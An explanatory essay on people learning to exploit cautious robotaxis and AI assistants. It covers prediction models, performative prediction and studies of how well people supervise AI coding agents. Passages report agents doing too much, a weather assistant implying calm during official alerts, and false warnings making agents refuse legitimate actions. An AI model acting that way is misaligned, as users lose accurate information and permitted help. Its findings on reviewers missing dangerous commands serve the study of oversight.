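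P(*b* | *x*; *β*) = e^(*βQ*(*x*, *b*)) / sum over all *b*′ of e^(*βQ*(*x*, *b*′))

If *β* is large, she almost always takes the best step, and if it is zero, every step is equally likely. Researchers usually call *β* the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, since a person who seems irrational may simply have seen something that the robot hasn't. After each step, the robot updates its belief about *β* with Bayes' rule:

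new belief in *β* = P(observed step | *x*; *β*) × old belief in *β* / total of the same product over all values of *β*

For example, suppose a woman is five metres from a door and can step one metre in any of four directions. The robot considers only two values of *β*, 10 and 0.05, the fixed values Fisac and colleagues used for comparison.

| Her next step | Total distance to the door | Probability if *β* = 10 | Probability if *β* = 0.05 |
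|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the door | 5.0 m | Over 99.99% | 26% |
| Left | 6.1 m | About 1 in 59,000 | 25% |
| Right | 6.1 m | About 1 in 59,000 | 25% |
| Away from the door | 7.0 m | About 1 in 500 million | 24% |

If the robot initially assigns both values equal probability, one step towards the door raises the probability of the higher value to 79%. A step to the left, perhaps to avoid spilt coffee, cuts it to about 1 in 15,000. The robot then predicts that she is almost equally likely to go in any direction, so it leaves her more room. The real system uses about ten values of *β* and gradually discounts older steps, so its confidence can recover.

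The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. When people walked round a coffee spill that wasn't in the robot's model, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. The two robots with fixed values of *β* came closer to the walker and took longer to arrive. When people headed for a destination that wasn't in the model, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one finished several seconds sooner. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) aims to make the method's predictions faster.

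These tests couldn't reveal exploitation, because a recorded walker can't respond to a robot. The model also assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot and expects it to avoid her. If people did react, the method could even encourage exploitation, because the robot gives more room to people who move unpredictably. Someone who noticed this could clear her path by weaving a little.

A low-confidence forecast is also less protective than a worst-case bound, because it describes someone who wanders at random rather than someone who heads for the robot on purpose. If each direction has a probability of about a quarter, the chance of five steps in a row straight at the robot is about 1 in 1,000, which is below the 1% chance of collision that the quadcopter accepted in its plans. The quadcopter keeps replanning, so it would detect her approach, but its planned speed was at most 0.25 metres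 per second and she walks at about 1 metre per second.

### People whose understanding changes

Planners built on games can predict a person's reactions, but someone can react to a robot repeatedly without learning anything about it, as Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, point out. They model the learning itself. The person has an internal model of the machine, *θ*, which changes with experience:

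next *θ* = *f*(initial *θ*, everything she has seen and done so far)

The pedestrian who saw *n* cars yield followed a simple rule of this kind in putting the chance of the next one yielding at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Tian and colleagues train a neural network to find the *f* that best explains how people's actions changed with practice. They don't choose a rule in advance, because people depart from ideal reasoning in many ways and may, for instance, miss part of what happens.

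With such a model, a planner could account for what drivers learn from each stop. When a crash meant a loss of only 20, a driver with no prior idea of how the cars behave needed nine encounters before going first was worth the risk. A planner with a good model of learning could predict that the ninth stop will change how this driver behaves from then on, whereas a planner that predicts only reactions treats the ninth stop like the first.

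Tian and colleagues tested a much simpler task, in which people steered a robot arm to four targets on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam. The software biased the arm in one direction, and participants had to learn to correct for it. In one condition they learned by themselves. In the other, the arm followed an equal mix of their commands and the robot's, which the robot selected to help them learn faster. Twelve people supplied the data for the model, and ten others took part in the test, each with three tries of about a minute per condition.

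The ten participants steered significantly better with the teaching robot (*p* = 0.001), but they didn't notice. Their ratings of their own performance and of how well they understood the arm did not differ significantly between conditions.

This is encouraging evidence that a machine can use a model of how people learn, but streets are harder. The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the network modeled one average way of learning, based on data from a dozen people. They shared the robot's goal, whereas Rojas and a Waymo compete to go first. The arm's bias stayed the same throughout a condition, while a car company can change its software once drivers have learned how the cars behave. The method relies on simplified equations of motion and preferences, and Tian and colleagues leave autonomous cars to future work.

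### A population that shifts with each release

A company could study how the behaviour of everyone around its cars changes when it changes the software, and might not need to know how any one person learns. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general machine-learning theory for this. A prediction is performative if it affects the thing it predicts. In an example from the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a navigation app that announces a quick route can fill it with traffic.

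Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution *D*. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the deployed model. If the model has settings *θ*, the data come from *D*(*θ*). For a driverless car, *θ* could include how readily it yields, and *D*(*θ*) would describe how people behave around cars with those settings.

Developers usually deal with shifting data by retraining. They collect data under the current settings, find and deploy the best settings for those data, then repeat. The following loop is a toy example with invented numbers.

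Let *m* be a car's caution, on a scale where designers would choose 1 if nobody ever forced a stop. People force 0.1*m* stops per mile, so they do it more often the more cautious the car is. The designers take frequent forced stops as a sign that the streets call for more care. After each release they count the forced stops per mile, *r*, and set caution in the next release to 1 + 5*r*. Since *r* is 0.1*m*,

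next *m* = 1 + 5 × 0.1*m* = 1 + 0.5*m*

| Release | Caution | Forced stops per mile expected from the last release | Forced stops per mile that people then make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.175 | 0.188 |
| In the end | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The designers always underestimate forced stops, but by less each time, and caution settles at 2. If people respond more strongly and force 0.25*m* stops per mile, the rule becomes next *m* = 1 + 1.25*m*. Caution then goes from 1 to 2.25, 3.81 and 5.77, and grows without limit. It settles only if people force fewer than 0.2*m* stops per mile.

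Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let *ε* be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the settings. Retraining converges if

*ε* < *γ*/*L*

where *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and *L* how strongly a change in the data or the settings can change the loss's slope. If the designers choose caution to minimise (*m* − 1 − 5*r*)², then *γ* is 2 and *L* is 10, so the limit is 0.2, as in the toy example. In a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their details to look creditworthy, Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining settled within a few rounds when the response was weak and never settled when it was very strong.

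People might also respond abruptly. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which behaviour flips when a setting crosses a threshold. In that example, no setting is the best one for the behaviour it produces, and retraining alternates between two settings forever.

### Stable and optimal policies

A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the behaviour that it produces. In the toy example, caution of 2 is stable, because the designers who measure the resulting forced stops choose 2 again. A policy is *performatively optimal* if no other policy would do better once people had adjusted to each of them:

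stable: *θ*ₛ minimises Loss(*θ*, *D*(*θ*ₛ))

optimal: *θ*ₒ minimises Loss(*θ*, *D*(*θ*))

A designer looking for the stable policy compares the options with people's behaviour held fixed, while one looking for the optimal policy lets that behaviour change with each option.

Suppose each forced stop also costs 5 units in delay and hard braking:

cost per mile = (*m* − 1 − 5*r*)² + 5*r*

The first part is the cost of too little or too much caution for the street. The second part makes no difference to designers who take *r* as given, because they think they can't change it. They still settle at 2, where *r* is 0.2 and the cost is 0 + 1 = 1. Designers who know that *r* is 0.1*m* can put that into the formula:

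cost per mile = (0.5*m* − 1)² + 0.5*m*

This cost is lowest when *m* is 1, at 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, and people then force half as many stops. So the stable policy's cost is a third higher than the optimal one's. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for many kinds of loss, the two policies are close when people respond only weakly.

Designers who have settled at 2 would find nothing wrong in their data, because their forecast of forced stops is exactly right and no other level of caution looks better on the streets they observe. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable policies to echo chambers in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title. They add that developers generally can't use data collected under one policy to learn how another would perform once people had responded to it.

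*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be accurate, on average, about the outcomes it causes in every group an analyst might check, and still have the highest possible loss. So a company that correctly forecasts forced stops year after year has shown that it understands its streets, but not that its cars drive on them in the best way.

There is also some reason to doubt the optimum. At a caution of 1, the toy car is less careful than the remaining forced stops require, and it scores best only because the formula lets reduced delay offset that shortfall. Giving injuries more weight would move the optimum closer to 2.

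### What to count after launch

The basic theory assumes that a policy produces the same behaviour however long it has been in use. But people take time to learn, so a company that measures their behaviour too early could misjudge how strongly they respond.

In the runaway version of the toy example, people eventually force 0.25 stops per mile when caution is 1. Suppose they start at zero and close a fifth of the remaining gap each month. After three months they force 0.12 stops per mile, and after a year 0.23. Designers who stopped counting after three months could easily believe they were in the version that settles, where the final rate at this level of caution is 0.1.

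In a staged deployment, a company starts with a few cars in a few districts and expands as evidence comes in. It can measure people's behaviour at each stage before starting the next. One useful measure is the number of forced stops per mile, though somebody has to check the recordings to see who had priority. Human-driven cars with the same sensors could provide a comparison on the same streets.

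Analysts can detect a change much sooner by counting forced stops than by counting crashes. To detect a 20% rise between two periods with reasonable confidence, they need about 220 events in the first period. If people forced one stop every 100 miles, an invented rate, there would be 220 stops in 22,000 miles. Waymo's cars had about 1.3 crashes per million miles in IIHS's comparison, so 220 crashes would take about 170 million miles, roughly as far as the company's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of 2025.

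The company should also record how late people enter the car's path. One way is to calculate how hard the car had to brake for each stop. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and takes half a second to respond. If someone steps out 20 metres ahead, the car has 15 metres left to brake and must slow by 3.3 metres per second each second. If the person steps out 12 metres ahead, it must slow by 7.1, which is close to the limit of 8 used in the earlier examples. A count of forced stops would not distinguish these two cases. The share of stops that needed very hard braking is more informative than the average, because a few dangerously late entries may barely change the average when most entries are early.

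Comparing people who are more and less familiar with the cars could show whether people are learning. If the same software causes more forced stops in districts where the cars have driven for a year than in similar districts where they have just arrived, experience is a likely reason. But companies tend to choose their first districts for features such as wide streets or good weather, which could also explain the difference. Choosing the order of districts at random would help, as would tracking each district from before its first car arrives. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes deploying a model as a causal intervention, like a medical treatment, and the same rules of evidence apply. Where random assignment isn't possible, companies may have to rely on methods like those in a 2024 paper by Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. *When Predictions Shape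 Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, cites that paper for estimating such effects without randomization.

Even a randomised comparison between districts could underestimate learning, because a video like Rojas's also reaches districts that have no robotaxis yet. The comparison would miss anything that people in all the districts learned at the same time.

### When a model of learning is worse than none

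Most of the evidence needed to model how people learn doesn't exist until the cars are on the road. Tian and colleagues could watch people learn to steer a robot arm in a few minutes, but learning to exploit a cautious car may take months. Developers have to make their safety case before people have had that time. Data from one city might help with the next, but only if people there learn in a similar way and the software hasn't changed much.

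Theories of driving could fill part of the gap. Melman and colleagues describe a driver model designed to keep risk acceptable instead of finding the best possible action. It reproduced many of the ways drivers adjust their speed and path, for example when the road narrows or oncoming traffic approaches. They also repeated classic adaptation experiments in a single simulator to compare how well the main theories predict drivers' behaviour. A developer could use models like these before launch, but they describe how drivers respond to roads and steering assistance. It is unclear whether they also describe how people respond to a car that gives way.

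A detailed but mistaken model can also be more dangerous than a crude limit. Suppose an automated car travelling at 12 metres per second moves into a lane 10 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 15. Its planner predicts that she will take a second to react and then slow by 2 metres per second each second, which would leave a gap of 4.75 metres when their speeds match. But if she has learned that these cars back off when someone refuses to make room, she may hold her speed and reach the car's bumper in 3.3 seconds unless it gets out of her way. A planner that assumed the worst would have merged behind her and lost a few seconds.

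One compromise is to use the model to choose only among actions that a worst-case analysis has accepted. If the model is wrong, the car loses time but stays within its guarantee. This fails where the worst case leaves no safe action, as happened with the automated car that Bahati and colleagues placed between two human drivers. They hope to learn the limits on human behaviour from data and revise them in real time while keeping formal guarantees. That would help the analysis keep up with people who become bolder. But limits that widen whenever people push in are a version of the designers' rule in the toy loop, and could make the car more cautious with every revision.

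### Influencing people on purpose

A machine that can predict how people will change can also try to change them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, where a model does better by fitting people as they are, and steering, where it does better by moving people towards behaviour that suits it. For a change from old settings *φ* to new settings *θ*,

final loss = Loss(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Loss(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Loss(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

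The first part is the loss if people keep behaving as they did under the old settings. The part in brackets is the effect of their changed behaviour.

In the toy example, the designers who lower caution from 2 to 1 gain only from steering, that is, from changing how people behave. On the day of the release, people still force 0.2 stops per mile, and the cost doubles from 1 to 2. It falls to 0.75 only once people have learned to push in less. Until then, the car is far less careful than its surroundings require, and people may learn that it has changed because it hits some of them.

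Influence can also be harmless or even kind, as when a car backs up a little to let someone go first. Blocking two lanes to push a driver into a third is harder to defend, because she gets no say and may gain nothing. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) argues that cars should be courteous as well as safe and efficient, and that courtesy helps to explain how people drive. A courteous planner would give some weight to the other driver's interests when choosing the car's move. Designers who work for the company that owns the car would still have to decide how much weight to give.

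The robot arm taught people about its bias by exaggerating it at first, so they learned the truth faster from behaviour that was briefly misleading. In other simulations, Tian and colleagues had robots shift a simulated person's goals or preferences, on the assumption that the robot's judgement was better. They warn that if a person's habits differ from what the method assumes, the robot could influence her in ways that nobody intended. Unlike the participants who steered better without noticing, pedestrians have not agreed to take part in a study.

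## Does the same loop arise with AI assistants and agents?

A chatbot can show caution by refusing a request, adding a warning or stopping to ask a question. An AI agent, which uses software tools to act on someone's behalf, can also ask permission before it deletes a file or sends a message. People who see this caution every day might start to count on it, much as Rojas counts on a Waymo to stop.

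A user might assume a request is safe because the assistant didn't refuse or give a warning. Someone who supervises an agent might check its work less the longer it behaves well. The user is relying on the assistant's caution, while the supervisor may only have noticed that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

### The user as part of the system

Bajcsy and Fisac argue for analysing safety as a loop for chatbots as well as cars. They take from control theory the idea that an action can do no harm now and still make a later disaster unavoidable, as when a car speeds up towards a traffic jam. In their chatbot example, a child asks for help preparing food, and the assistant tells her to use a bowl. The advice sounds harmless, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. Checking only the assistant's words would not reveal this risk, because the harm depends on what the child does next.

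Their model therefore describes the state of an interaction in three parts: the outside world, the AI's internal summary of the conversation, and the person's beliefs and intentions. The AI's action might be its next sentence or an online order, and the person's might be a reply or a purchase. If *h* stands for the person's beliefs and intentions, each exchange changes them:

next *h* = *f*(*h*, the AI's action, the person's action, whatever else she observes)

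A static human model has no such equation. The failure set contains every state that violates one of the person's critical needs, for instance because she is injured or financially ruined. The AI can't observe all of these states directly. For example, a chatbot may not notice that it has badly hurt someone's feelings. In practice, the AI therefore has to avoid any state that it judges might be a failure.

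The analysis then treats the conversation as the same kind of worst-case game that engineers solve for two cars. It looks for states from which the AI can keep the person safe whatever she does, within a set of actions the designers consider conceivable. The designers can make this set as wide as they like, or leave out reckless actions, such as those she knows will harm her.

An assistant designed only for safety would be too cautious to be useful. Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter that lets the assistant do its job and overrides an action only if a backup policy could no longer keep the person safe afterwards. They prove that a conversation that starts safe will avoid every failure the AI can recognise, as long as the filter predicts correctly and the person stays within the set of behaviours it allows for. Before their proposal, engineers had built such filters only for physical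 machines. Bajcsy and Fisac expect assurances for chatbots to be statistical for the foreseeable future, and they call their examples of GPT-4 recognising household hazards anecdotal.

The proof covers users who learn, but only if the set of human responses includes what they learn to do. Suppose the assistant has pointed out every kitchen hazard for months, and the child no longer looks for them herself. One missing warning is now more dangerous for her than for a child who has never used an assistant. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that designers could ask a language model for plausible human responses when defining the set. A model that learned from people who had no such assistant might omit this child's behavior.

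### Treating silence as approval

Psychologists call a similar effect with labels on text the implied truth effect. When some claims carry a warning, people think the unlabelled ones are more accurate than they are. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which describes a tool that highlights possible fallacies on web pages, reports that one participant worried people might assume anything the tool had not highlighted was fine.

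Some users want assistants to warn them about risks. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions, one participant thought every risky case they had seen should simply produce a warning to consult a real doctor. Someone who expects that warning could easily feel reassured when it doesn't appear.

That reassurance can be false. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested a weather assistant on real cases in which an official alert was in force. When the assistant had no access to the alerts, 26 of its 69 responses implied that conditions were calm. Instructing it to disclose that it lacked this access did not help, as 31 of 69 responses then implied calm. The assistant never explicitly denied that there was an alert, so a user would have had to notice the omission. The study examined only the assistant's answers, so we don't know how many people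 would have believed them.

People may also pay little attention to warnings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. The more explicit warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but had limited effect on whether its advice swayed them. If people take so little notice of a warning, they may not read much into its absence either. But these warnings stayed on the screen throughout, so participants couldn't learn to expect a warning only when something was wrong.

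This research makes this kind of reliance plausible but doesn't measure it, because none of the studies followed people as they learned when an assistant warns them and when it doesn't.

### What a good record does

Researchers have better evidence on how an assistant's record affects trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had an AI advise them on five of these. In one experiment, with 420 participants, the AI argued for either the right answer in all of the first four rounds or a wrong answer in all four. In the fifth round, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly with great confidence. Half the participants learned the correct answer after every round.

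The table shows how many of those who discussed the questions with the AI gave up their correct answer in the fifth round.

| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Participants who knew that the AI had been right four times usually followed its advice when it then made a mistake. Those who never learned the answers seemed to treat a good and a bad adviser about equally, as the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Jones and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that trust tends to start high, without having to build up first, and to fall when people see errors.

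People sometimes followed the AI even after seeing it make mistakes. In an earlier experiment, participants felt unsure about the last question, and the AI persuaded 61% of those who had just seen it get four answers wrong.

These rates don't apply directly to an ordinary assistant, because the researchers had instructed the AI to be as persuasive as possible, including with false claims. Participants were also trusting its knowledge, not its caution. But feedback mattered in the study, and people using an assistant can get it much later than pedestrians do. Rojas sees within seconds whether the Waymo has stopped for her. Someone who asks an assistant about a diet or an investment may wait years to find out whether the advice was good, and may never know. This makes it hard for users to learn how often the assistant should have refused or warned them, even though they can quickly learn how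 often it does.

### How people supervise agents

The largest body of data on supervision comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. They could also interrupt Claude while it worked.

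| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, by letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If they had just become careless, they would probably have interrupted less often.

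This reading is reasonable, but others also fit the figures. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also have eventually changed a default setting that they never liked. The analysis included only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been readier to trust Claude from the beginning.

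Interruptions are also a rough measure of supervision. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The rise from 5% to 9% therefore doesn't show whether experienced users catch more or fewer dangerous actions.

A later experiment tested whether people catch dangerous commands when an agent asks for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared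 after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual. People who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic published the results to support replacing human approval with an automatic check. Still, one would expect this decline if each harmless prompt makes the next seem less worth reading. Like the Tesla drivers who got used to attention reminders, the testers could keep working with very little effort.

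The decline makes only a small difference, because the testers caught few dangerous commands even early in a session. Out of 100 such commands, they would miss about 83 early in a session and 95 later, or 14% more. Assuming that a person reads every prompt would be a far bigger mistake than measuring attention early in a session and assuming that it lasts.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of these actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve without paying attention. The same users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they pay attention when the choice is substantial.

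Fatigue may explain lapses in review as much as trust does. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that an agent that asks for approval more often can be less safe. This result comes from a model, not from observing people, but it fits what the testers did.

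A visible failure can restore some attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users were more likely to spot a hidden defect in an agent's work if the agent had just failed visibly. This advantage shrank if the agent produced one correct result between the failure and the defect. Similarly, the pedestrians in Leeds regained much of their trust as soon as the misleading light worked again.

### Is this exploitation?

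Some users knowingly accept a risk to save time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Some did this because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. But the reports leave out users who did the same and came to no harm.

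It is also unclear whether these users were counting on the agent to refuse, warn or ask before it did any harm. Claude Code gives people some reason to count on this, because on complex tasks it stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it. A user who has noticed this may feel free to stop watching the agent. Anthropic's figures don't show whether a user relies on Claude to stop and ask or just thinks it is good at programming.

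An experiment on permissions comes a little closer to showing this loop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions by hand approved 40% of the prompts for actions that went too far. People who had first written rules for the agent approved 67%. They may have relaxed because they felt their rules protected them. But the rules also determined which actions they were asked about, and they may have chosen to be asked about the ones they were inclined to allow.

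There is fair evidence that people check agents less as a session goes on, but very little that they learn to exploit an assistant's caution. The nearest thing to a forced stop is a finding in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) that false warnings could make cautious agents hold back from legitimate actions in simulated tasks. No people took part, so the study doesn't show that anyone has learned to exploit this weakness.

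### What carries over from the road

The reward for relying on the machine is much the same in both settings. A developer who approves a prompt without reading it saves a few seconds, as Rojas does at a stop sign, and usually nothing bad happens. The developer also uses the same software repeatedly, so a habit that worked yesterday will probably work today.

A developer who skips checking an agent's action risks far less than a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. The pedestrian stood to lose 1,000 units in a crash and needed to see 499 cars yield before stepping out made sense. Suppose the developer has the same payoffs, except that he loses only 3 units if the agent does something harmful. Skipping the check is then worthwhile if the agent is safe more than half the time, and a developer who started with no idea how safe it was would believe that after one good experience.

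The total harm may be just as large as before even if most of it falls on others, such as customers whose records the agent deletes. If they lose 997 and the developer loses 3, a person who cared equally about everyone would still want 499 good experiences. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) similarly argues that when a system automatically reverses agents' mistakes, developers gain from letting the agents guess and fail more often, while somebody else bears the burden of the constant repairs. In medicine, the harm could fall on patients. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts that clinicians will often miss findings that an AI leaves out, though it did not measure whether they do.

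Fear for their own safety discourages people from stepping in front of a car. A developer who harms strangers has no comparable warning when he clicks, though he may feel guilty afterwards.

AI systems also change faster than most machines on the road. In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, a member of the Claude Code team said she read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" when the product was new, and delegated more with each generation of the model. If the newer models make fewer mistakes, she is right to check less. So a drop in checking doesn't show that people have become complacent unless someone also measures how often the agent makes mistakes.

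Developers adjust their systems in response to how people use them, which can create the kind of loop that performative prediction describes. Suppose users complain about constant warnings, and the developer makes the next version warn less often. Someone who learned from the old version that no warning meant safety will now get fewer warnings, and may have no way to tell that the absence of a warning is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

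## What can designers and lawmakers do, and at what cost?

The developer of an AI assistant can make it warn people less often, and a robotaxi company can make its cars give way less readily, as Waymo has done. The Wall Street Journal report *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, as saying that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He says that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change.

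### Driving more assertively

Waymos used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same moment as another car. Now they cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Jennifer Jeffries, who once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car, used to avoid taking Waymos downtown but now takes them there happily.

Some of the driving that saves passengers time is worse for other people on the road. Marc Schreiber was still on a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate, as soon as he had passed its front end. At a four-way stop with several lanes, another Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting for its turn, which is roughly what Rojas does to Waymos. Police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn, but California law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver.

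Assertive driving should make exploitation harder in one respect, because a car that sets off promptly on its turn leaves less time for somebody to slip in ahead of it. But if Rojas is already in the junction, the car still has to brake. None of the reports on the new driving style shows whether people force fewer stops because of it. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) says that the cars are still very cautious when people are near a crosswalk, and that angry or drunk people still hold them in place by standing close. It asks whether a car should drive away from an attacker even if it might hit him or a bystander. As long as the answer is no, the car's caution puts its passengers at risk.

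Less hesitation could make driverless cars safer, though for reasons that have little to do with exploitation. Understanding AI examined 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026. When Waymo's cars had made a mistake, it was almost always excessive caution. In one case, a car that had strayed onto a freeway stopped in the right-hand lane for over two minutes, until an SUV going around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet to the road below. In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, but the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle in only six of those. Even if people had forced all six stops, a car that did not yield would have avoided few of the rear-end crashes, and might have hit the people it stopped for.

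More assertive driving could also worsen Waymo's safety record. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* reports that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than modern human-driven cars with driver assistance, and raises the question of whether the company can maintain that record if its cars drive more assertively.

A car designed to look for ways past obstructions must also distinguish those it may pass from those it must not. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that on 6 November 2026, a Waymo on a freeway south of San Francisco tried to get round a line of police cars holding back traffic while officers cleared debris. Police had to swerve into the gap to stop it. Potter doesn't connect the incident with the change in driving style, and the car may have misread an unusual scene.

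### Threats, real and bluffed

In the earlier payoff table, pedestrians do better by waiting once the car drives on in just over 0.2% of meetings. A car that did this would restore the deterrent that human drivers provide by accident, but it would have to hit some of the people who stepped out anyway.

The earlier street example, with its invented numbers, gives a rough idea of the harm this threat could do. Someone stepped out once in 10,000 crossings, and a driverless car that always tried to stop hit one in 10,000 of those people. Suppose the threat keeps step-outs this rare, and the cars deliberately hit one in 500 of the people who step out. That comes to one collision per 5 million crossings. If the cars always tried to stop, step-outs would have to become 20 times as common to cause as many collisions. The threat would spare passengers many hard stops, but the people injured would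 include children and anyone who had never heard of it.

People could watch hundreds of cars yield without learning that the cars are programmed to occasionally not yield, so the company would have to announce its policy. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox note that the law might treat a resulting collision as premeditated by the programmers, and a death as murder.

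One developer suggested that a car could "safely" lurch towards a pedestrian, scaring them off without injuring them. Paul Hansen, who mentions the idea in an editorial, expects it to work a few times, until pedestrians learn that the threat is empty.

People might learn quickly that the lurch is a bluff. Suppose those who see a car lurch think there is a 10% chance that the threat is real, and that if it is real, the car will drive on half the time. They would then put their chance of being hit at 5%, far above the 0.2% below which stepping out is worthwhile. Each time somebody steps out and the car stops, the threat becomes less believable. After five such encounters, the estimated chance of being hit falls to about 0.17%, and stepping out is worthwhile again. A phone video of five teenagers doing this could be enough to convince a whole city. The company could restore people's fear only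 by carrying out the threat or inventing a new bluff, and passengers would feel every lurch while the old bluff remained in use.

### Small penalties

A car could instead do something unpleasant but harmless to people who push in front of it, and really do it. When the car is certain to stop, stepping out is worth 2 units more than waiting, so a penalty deters people if

chance of the penalty × size of the penalty > 2

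A crash leaves the pedestrian 1,001 units worse off than crossing safely, so a 0.2% chance of one is enough to deter stepping out. To have the same effect, a penalty worth 20 units would have to follow more than one step-out in ten, and a penalty worth 4 units more than half of them. Camara and Fox describe this use of milder but more frequent penalties as trading frequency for severity. They mention horns and water jets, and propose that a car could make pushy pedestrians uncomfortable by coming too close.

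They base this on proxemics, the study of how much space people like to keep from others. The anthropologist Edward Hall proposed that personal space runs from about 0.45 to 1.2 metres. Camara and Fox developed a way to estimate how discomfort changes with distance from recorded encounters, so that a car's software could weigh discomfort against lost time.

The idea is more humane than a threat of collision, but a car can do this safely only at very low speed. A car moving at walking pace, 1.4 metres per second, needs 0.8 metres to stop if it responds in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. That is most of the 1.2 metres left when it enters somebody's personal space, and the person might stumble. A small delivery robot could perhaps manage this, but a taxi at 50 km/h could not. Rojas, inside her own car, might not care how close a Waymo came as long as it didn't touch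 her.

The discomfort also might not last. People dislike having a stranger stand too close even when they are in no danger, so they might keep disliking it when a car comes too close. But if part of the discomfort comes from fear, that part could fade, as the fear of a lurching car would. Camara and Fox's review describes no test in which a car deterred anyone this way.

The car would also have to judge who deserved a penalty. A man crossing slowly because of a bad hip looks much like someone holding up the car on purpose, and he would suffer more from a jet of water. Camara and Fox find almost no precedent for engineers building civilian machines that deliberately harm the public, even slightly, and consider the legal position unclear. The closest case they know of is an experiment in which Facebook showed some users sad news without their consent, which many people thought unethical.

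### Hiding the driverless cars

If people can't tell which cars are driverless, they have to treat every car as if a distracted human might be driving it. According to Şahin and colleagues, some companies have run trials with unmarked cars to prevent bullying. But an empty driver's seat is hard to hide, and the way a car drives might also reveal that it's driverless.

In *Are you a robot?*, Maresca, Grazioli and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could recognise automated cars by their driving. They recorded 260 pairs of one-minute scenes in a simulator, from a car following another. Baidu's Apollo software drove the car in front in one scene of each pair, and a licensed driver steered it with a gaming wheel in the other. The best software identified the type of driver about 80% of the time from the car's position and size in the video, against 50% for guessing. With data on the car's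 speed, acceleration and position in its lane, it reached about 93%.

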